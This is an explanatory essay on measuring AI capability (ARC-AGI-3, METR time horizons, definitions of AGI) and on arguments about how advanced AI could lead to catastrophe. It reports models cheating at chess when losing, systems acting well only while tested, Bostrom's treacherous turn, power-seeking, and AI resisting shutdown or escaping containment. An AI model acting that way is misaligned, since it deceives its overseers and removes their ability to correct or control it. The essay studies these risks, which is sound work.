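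Practice with a test's format may also raise a model's score more than it raises the general ability that the score should measure. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the previous record was 7.8 per cent, and ARC Prize attributed this to better reasoning. But The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 did no better than Anthropic's Fable 5, which it had beaten by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its own predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. Many of ARC Prize's human participants had presumably practised too, by playing computer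 games.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so that if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

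$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- *t* is the time that the task takes a human expert.
- *p*(*t*) is the probability that the model completes a task of that length.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.
- β (beta) is the steepness of the curve, or how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the length at which *p* is 0.8, which is *h* divided by 4 to the power of 1/β. If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is one hour. If β is 0.5, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. So two models can have the same 50% horizon but very different reliability on shorter tasks. Even when β is 1, the 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

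A system that fails half the time has not clearly surpassed people. It can try again, though, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Retrying helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success. In that case, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94 per cent of the time. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third, and only if somebody can tell which attempt worked.

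The people in METR's baseline are skilled. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. But they start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would be faster. METR therefore thinks its human times are probably too long, which makes the models look better. Leaving out the people who failed has the opposite effect, at least if they would have needed longer than the others.

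### Why the horizon stopped ranking the strongest models

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. If β is 1, the formula gives a model that solves 70 per cent of eight-hour tasks a 50% horizon of about 19 hours. The horizon rises to 32 hours at 80 per cent and 72 hours at 90 per cent. With 30 such tasks, three more successes would move the model from 32 hours to 72.

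*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported that METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that METR had measured human times for only five of them. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed that the warnings about measurement noise were meant seriously. The choice of statistical model also started to matter more. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described a mistake in the fitting procedure. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier models by less. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite, so the suite can't show which of two models is better if both have horizons above 16 hours.

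METR has since extended the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones. It should separate strong models better, but the human times for those long tasks are estimates, so the top of the scale depends less on measured human performance.

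In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the more basic complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. METR largely accepts the point about tidiness, and has itself found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because employees probably give a better model harder jobs, which can keep its success rate flat while its ability rises.

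### Uneven capability profiles

METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If two fields differed by a factor of 100, a model with a ten-hour horizon in one would have a six-minute horizon in the other. People call such an uneven capability profile "jagged".

Part of the reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for good results, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

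Models also have different weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores of 69.9 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65.5 for GPT-6 Astra on a programming test. On RoboDojo, in which models control a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scores 64.9 per cent and Astra 29.8. These figures compare the models only with each other, so they don't show whether Fable 5.2 handles a robot better than a person would.

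Some of the unevenness comes from the tests. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades, yet the same model scored 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people can learn. Its score rose after OpenAI changed two settings, so the gap in its abilities was smaller than it had looked, but the new score was still far from perfect.

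Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The phrase makes sense if AGI only has to handle "most" tasks, but it is a contradiction under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires AGI to match an educated adult in all ten domains.

### GPT-6 Astra under four definitions

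ARC Prize has compared GPT-6 Astra's play with people's in detail, which makes it a better example than newer models, including its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. ARC Prize's baseline suits this definition well. It tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Because this leaves out people who gave up, the standard is somewhat higher than the median participant's performance. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the median adult would score close to zero. Astra probably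 meets Genewein and colleagues' definition, but games and mathematics are a small part of human cognitive activity, so these results leave some doubt about whether it reaches the median on most tasks. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life.

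The standard in OpenAI's charter is a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The evidence suggests that Astra does not meet it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Astra is older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so it would be unlikely to do better. Epoch's work is a tiny sample of the economy, but research at a computer should suit these models better than most jobs do.

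Autonomy is also in doubt. Naam reads OpenAI's internal data as suggesting that its models are much less dependable on real research tasks than on tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that AI was speeding it up considerably, but that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. So Astra probably meets the definition of AGI proposed by a group of Google DeepMind researchers, but it does not meet the definition used by the company that built it.

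The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Astra may come close in mathematics, since the FrontierMath problems come from many specialities and few people, if any, could solve nearly all of them. Its record on ARC-AGI-3 is much less relevant here than it was for AGI, because beating the median player doesn't show that a system would beat the best one. Astra did not beat even the median player on 4 per cent of levels. It also falls short of Epoch's employees at their own work, so it is well below this standard.

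Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, an ASI must outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts who have ten years to work. Nobody can run that experiment, but open problems in mathematics offer a rough substitute because they compare a machine with everyone who has already tried to solve them. OpenAI says that Astra has helped solve some long-standing problems. Genewein and colleagues mention similar results, including an OpenAI proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A correct proof on a famous problem means that a machine has done something a whole field had failed to do, but few people may have tried to solve an obscure one. Developers are also more likely to announce their models' successes than their failures, so the announcements don't show how often the models succeed. Even a high success rate would cover only mathematics, and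 an ASI must outperform the experts at virtually everything else too.

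## How greater capability is supposed to lead to harm

Chess programs have played better than any human for about two decades without endangering anyone. A machine that could outperform tens of thousands of experts at almost everything might be just as harmless, if it did the work people gave it and stopped when they asked. People who fear such a machine therefore have to explain why it would do something else and why nobody could prevent it.

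### The analogy with other species

Gorillas are stronger than people, yet people decide whether gorillas survive, and the usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. People might put themselves in the gorillas' position by building machines more intelligent than themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

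In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) calls the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. A single person without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People's power over other species seems to depend at least as much on technology, inherited knowledge and cooperation in large groups as on individual intelligence. AI systems could gain all three, but scoring higher than a person on a test doesn't mean they have them.

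Unlike chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer human evolution, people choose how to train AI systems and what to connect them to. The comparison therefore also fails in a way that favours people, but the main dispute is whether those choices give them enough control.

The analogy holds only in that a powerful species can do great harm without meaning to. People drove many animal species to extinction by clearing land for farms, though most of the farmers had nothing against them.

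### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could have any goal, that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and that a machine with a large enough lead could overcome all opposition.

He calls the claim about goals the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like axes at right angles. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith's example is a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't change its goal to winning or reducing poverty.

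The thesis is a good answer to people who expect a very intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it, but it only concerns what is possible. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with observing that some goals could still accompany high intelligence far more often than others. A developer who trains a model on human writing and rewards it for being helpful isn't picking its goals at random, so the thesis gives no reason to expect bad goals, even though it removes one reason to expect good ones.

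Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Whether its goal is to cure a disease or to make paper clips, a machine will make more progress with more computers and none after it is switched off.

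An experiment by OpenAI shows a simple form of this. Two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Although neither team earned rewards for touching the objects, both learned to take control of them, and the hiders learned to lock them in place. Carlsmith cautions that it isn't clear how much planning the agents did, and controlling blocks in a game is very different from controlling a power station.

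A reason to seek power may also be too weak to act on. If a system's only goal is to finish a translation in the next ten minutes, taking over a data centre would waste time. Carlsmith therefore limits the claim to systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and pursue a goal their designers didn't intend. AlphaGo makes plans but represents nothing beyond the Go board, so it wouldn't seek such power.

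Bostrom's remaining premise is that one machine could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He expects an intelligent machine to cooperate while it is weak and turn against its developers only when it can win, because they would correct it if it openly resisted sooner. If he is right, years of good behaviour would be poor evidence that a machine is safe.

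Even together, these premises don't show that catastrophe is likely, because a machine with good goals could also acquire resources and win. Bostrom thought bad goals were likely partly because it is much easier to program a machine to calculate the digits of pi than to care about human welfare. That reason is weaker now, because developers no longer write goals in code and today's language models can describe human values in detail. The question now is whether training makes a model act on those values, including in situations not covered in training.

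### The intelligence explosion

Leading AI developers are seldom far apart, so the idea that one could gain a decisive advantage also needs explaining. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. At today's pace, that lead is too small for anyone to dominate. But if progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of the paper, which has the same title, warns that modest leads could therefore become decisive, and that even the prospect of this could provoke international conflict.

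The paper appeared in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. They call AI improving AI an intelligence explosion only if it compresses years of advances into months or less.

Skill at AI research receives special attention because it is the one skill that can improve all the others, including itself. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, because it happens almost entirely on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and the companies have a strong commercial motive and detailed records of how their staff work. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent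 in August. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can almost immediately start using a better model to develop the next one, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

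The workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research. That would be the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

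Whether this workforce would make progress faster and faster depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}\,E^{\lambda}$$

- *A* is the quality of AI software, and *dA*/*dt* is the speed at which it improves.
- *E* is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- λ (lambda) is the benefit of extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
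- β (beta) is the rate at which new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* to the power of λ − β. This rate rises over time if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is below 1, the rate falls even though the workforce keeps growing.

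Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data on three areas of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, close to the recent pace. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

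Those numbers are uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90 per cent interval for *r* includes values below 1. The average λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that λ is at most 1 in the growth theory behind the equation, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. That figure is only an illustration, because capping λ would require estimating β again. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that computing power grew over the same years as the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more computers.

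Computing power could also limit the explosion directly. If researchers have to test each new idea at a scale that grows with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't start an explosion. Nobody knows yet whether small experiments would be enough. Tasks that AI can't automate are another possible bottleneck. If AI makes 90 per cent of the work instantaneous and people still do the other 10 per cent at their old speed, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast, however good the AI gets.

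Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time each trip around the loop takes. In some models, capability rises towards infinity by a particular date, but Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, but training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Developers can improve a model after training, and more efficient methods shorten the training itself, though nobody knows how much either can help. A fast explosion that stops well short of infinity can still leave people dangerously far behind.

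Ord also points out that models of this kind usually measure efficiency, so they describe an explosion of labour. Millions of copies of a mediocre researcher might not have the idea that one brilliant researcher would, and they might coordinate badly, as the economic model by Imas and colleagues suggests.

An intelligence explosion isn't itself a harm either, and it could bring medical cures forward by years. Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which it could make things worse:

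- Dangers could grow faster than defences. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.
- People could lose oversight of the research as they do less of it. Ord adds that a single misaligned system could then deliberately corrupt all its successors.
- A state or company that got far ahead could escape the checks that others now place on it.

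Only the loss of oversight requires a misaligned machine. The other two could happen even if every system did exactly what its operators wanted.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's own argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, plan in pursuit of objectives, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single dominant machine. He divided the route from building such systems to an existential catastrophe (roughly, the loss of humanity's long-term potential) into six premises, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

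| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
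| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises.

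Changing one number can change the total a lot. If the probability that safe systems are much harder to build is 80 per cent instead of 40, the total doubles to 10.3 per cent. If damage of about a trillion dollars has only a 10 per cent chance of growing into the loss of all human power, the total falls to 1.3 per cent. Carlsmith says this escalation is not at all a foregone conclusion. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thinks governments and companies might well "get their act together" after a disaster of that size, though he is far from sure.

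Multiplying many probabilities can also make a danger look smaller than it is. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the result. Six premises at 90 per cent each give only 53 per cent. Carlsmith tried to correct for this with a version that has three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. He deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the second version isn't an independent check. When he put low and high estimates into the original version, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He adds that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which may have affected his judgement.

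So the total is best read as a summary of one person's opinions. The list of premises is more useful, because with it, people who disagree about the danger have to say which premises they dispute. Someone who thinks companies will prefer specialised tools to planning agents rejects a different premise from someone who thinks testing will catch dangerous systems before deployment, and different evidence would change their minds.

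### Capability, propensity and an enabling environment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for a loss of control. A system must have capabilities that let it undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and an environment that enables it to do so. These conditions correspond to a system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances, which Carlsmith thinks developers can try to control.

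A worrying experiment may be weaker evidence of danger than it seems. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking, describes a study by Bondarenko and colleagues in which language models had to win against a chess program. When they were losing, some of them cheated by manipulating the game. This is evidence of a propensity to cheat, but a model that cheats at chess may be unable to escape its developer's computers. The paper lists agency, deception, awareness of its own situation, the ability to copy itself and adapt, and skill at AI research as capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

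A system's awareness of its own situation is particularly important for testing, because a system that knows it is being tested can behave well just until the test ends. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the risk depends on some systems knowing that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

Experts disagree on which capabilities would be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing evidence of all the relevant capabilities but judges them still insufficient for a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scores existing studies partly on whether they measure what they claim to and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. It finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios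 and attributes this to immature tests rather than low risk. Such tests can exaggerate a danger as easily as miss one, so the finding should lower confidence both among those who expect a loss of control and among those who doubt it.

The environment includes the people meant to oversee the AI. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A company can have a person approve every action of an AI agent and still have little oversight if rejecting an action means an extra hour of work.

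The three conditions aren't independent. A system that is good at finding software flaws may be able to break out of the environment meant to contain it, and one that is good at persuasion may be able to talk its operators into giving it more access. So the more capable a system is, the less its developers can count on the other two conditions to keep it safe.

### Whether human level is the right threshold

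None of the three conditions mentions human-level intelligence. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Russell wrote that any "sufficiently capable" intelligent system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. How capable is sufficient depends on the task, the machine's opportunities and the people trying to stop it.

Carlsmith's more specific standard requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research, engineering, and business, military or political strategy. He thinks this standard is easier to meet than AGI or superintelligence, and that it may include some systems that aren't very dangerous. Bostrom's similar list of skills that could help a machine gain power includes hacking, social manipulation and strategy.

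Particular skills seem to be a better measure of danger than average ability across all cognitive tasks. A system at the median human level on everything would meet some definitions of AGI, but it would have no obvious way to overpower anyone unless millions of copies worked well together. A system that could break into almost any computer network would be dangerous whether or not it was an AGI. The *Singapore Consensus* accordingly recommends continuous monitoring of models with the strongest hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they can power agents that operate without people.

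Carlsmith says that the power a given skill brings can shift dramatically as technology and society change, which is a problem for the list of skills. A program that finds software flaws better than any person gives its user a great advantage while defenders rely on people, but a much smaller one once defenders have the same program. Chan and colleagues think that AI could surpass people in fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. Carlsmith has yet to see a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for the danger, and doubts that there is one.

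Human level matters for the intelligence explosion because, as long as people have to do part of the research, their speed limits the whole process. A great deal may therefore change when AI can take over the last few tasks. The relevant human level here is that of the researchers at a few companies, not of people in general. In a struggle over control, an AI would instead have to overcome its overseers and all their tools.

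### Near-certainty and its critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals, and many different sets of goals could produce that behaviour. Evolution, for example, selected people for having surviving descendants, and people ended up liking sweet food so much that they invented sweeteners with no nutritional value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want something equally far from what its makers intended. It would then use the planet's resources for its own ends, and people would have no chance to correct the mistake.

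Carlsmith's figures show how unusual this confidence is. If his powerful planning systems are possible and companies have strong incentives to build them, his original numbers imply about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a much more capable machine, but most of it must come from how they judge the chance of giving a machine acceptable goals. Their argument shows that training doesn't guarantee the intended goals, but not that the results will nearly always be lethal. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately test and retrain a model many times. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that tests on weaker systems are a poor guide to how a system strong enough to win against humanity would behave.

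People who don't share their certainty can still be alarmed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress and a good outcome. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, denies that intelligent machines would seek power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that the drive to survive and dominate comes from evolution. AI systems never had to compete for food or mates, so they would have this drive only if somebody built it in. Russell answers that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee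 if it's dead. LeCun has replied that anyone able to build such a machine wouldn't be foolish enough to give it goals without safeguards.

Russell's argument about instincts is stronger than LeCun's, and the hide-and-seek experiment supports it. LeCun's reply shifts the dispute to whether safeguards will work. LeCun's position is strongest for systems that do short, narrow tasks, where power is of little use. It is weaker for agents that run a business or a research programme for months, which are the systems companies most want to build.

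Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will become very capable but deny that capability is the same as power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people's power comes far more from technology than from their brains. They compare AI with electricity, which was slow to raise productivity because factory owners first had to reorganise the work. In their view, an AI system has to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone gives it an important one, and audits, limited access and fail-safes can keep it under control even if its goals are imperfect. They also think some tasks leave little room for superhuman skill, and predict that AI won't forecast events such as elections much better than trained teams of people, because so much depends on chance.

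This seriously challenges Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage and Carlsmith's premise that the damage would grow until people lost all power. One reply is that a system good at hacking or deception could take power that nobody gave it. Another is that new technology spreads slowly through hospitals and factories but quickly inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at these companies now delegate all their coding to AI, which hardly any did a year earlier, and that much of the research could become automated without outsiders noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most of the economy, but the intelligence explosion would begin in a few companies that have strong reasons to trust their own systems early.

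David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that an intelligence explosion would get far. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, maintaining the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also points to bottlenecks and to fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady improvement.

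The best reply is that past research never had a workforce that grew with its own results. Better chips didn't produce more chip designers, but better AI systems could supply more AI researchers. *r* measures this effect, and its central estimates are above 1, though not by enough to be sure that the true value is. Thorstad's case against rapid growth is therefore still reasonable. It weakens Good's and Bostrom's arguments more than Carlsmith's, in which AI systems could become dangerous at an ordinary pace, with many in use and none far ahead of the others.

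## Extinction and existential catastrophe

The death of every human is the standard example of an existential catastrophe, but the term covers much more. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 per cent, and in his scenario nearly everyone permanently loses power, which people might survive. The 2023 statement mentions only extinction.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft and a fatal car crash may each affect one person, but the victim can recover only from the theft. At the global level, he calls a disaster "endurable" if humanity could recover or find ways of coping. His examples include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. An existential risk is one whose outcome would wipe out the intelligent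 life that began on Earth, or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence twice in that paper. It might kill everyone, for example by turning the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem somebody gave it. Or it might take over and run the world according to its faulty goals. He lists this second outcome separately because it would not necessarily cause extinction.

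Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk is now one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth or a drastic and lasting loss of its "potential for desirable future development". He also replaced his earlier categories with four classes that depend on "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible.

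- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or stops advancing.
- Flawed realization: humanity gets there, but in a way that wastes most of what it could have achieved and that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them permanently.

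The word "premature" is necessary because humanity can't last for ever. Bostrom calls it an existential success if people realise a good part of their potential and die out only when the universe can no longer support them. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would consider fairly harmless. In 2002 he had said that voluntary extinction wouldn't count if it really were better not to exist.

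Bostrom groups such different outcomes together because he thinks they all destroy the future. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If a billion people were alive at any given time during those years and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ more lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. The calculation assumes that lives that haven't begun count as much as those already under way, which many people reject.

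### What "potential" means

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers this definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what gets "locked in": a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but terrible (unrecoverable dystopia).

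Everything then depends on what potential is. One answer is that it is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves rejects this with the example of a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1 per cent chance of falling. The best possible future is still open, so humanity would have lost no potential, yet most people would call this a catastrophe. She prefers to ask how much an event lowers the expected value of the future, that is, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In simplified notation, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

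$$E(V) - E_C(V) > \alpha\,[E(V) - E_X(V)]$$

- *V* is the value of the way things turn out, and *E*(*V*) is its expected value before the event.
- *E* with the subscript *C* is the expected value if the event happened.
- *E* with the subscript *X* is the expected value if humanity immediately but painlessly went extinct.
- α (alpha) is a large fraction below 1, which Greaves leaves open.

Suppose the future is worth 100 units, extinction 0, life under the dictatorship 5, and α is 0.8. If there is a 1 per cent chance of returning to 100, the dictatorship has an expected value of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The loss is about 94, which is above the threshold of 80. Greaves also specifies that *C* must cause the loss. Otherwise, finding proof that an existing dictatorship was permanent would count as a catastrophe, even though the proof would only reveal a loss that an earlier event had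 caused.

The formula uses extinction as its benchmark, so it fails for anyone who thinks extinction wouldn't be very bad. Greaves lists several views that lead people to think this. Some think only harm to particular people matters, and people who never exist aren't harmed. Some think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. Others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without humans. Greaves points out that people with these views may still fear a permanent tyranny, but would need another benchmark for it.

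### Tyranny, fixed values and vast suffering

A tyranny becomes an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. Past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, an army invaded or the people revolted. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that constant surveillance, along with drugs or other ways of altering people's brains, might make a regime impossible to overthrow. In 2002 he had described how AI could lead to such a regime. If a small group controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals, the whole future might reflect that group's values, even without misalignment.

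Value lock-in is the more general case in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it. Bostrom illustrates how this could happen without a tyrant by imagining a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, it could seem wonderful at the time and turn out to be a dreadful mistake. If the governments of 1700 had been able to lock in their values, many would have made slavery permanent. An AI system that faithfully preserved today's values could likewise entrench mistakes that people haven't noticed yet.

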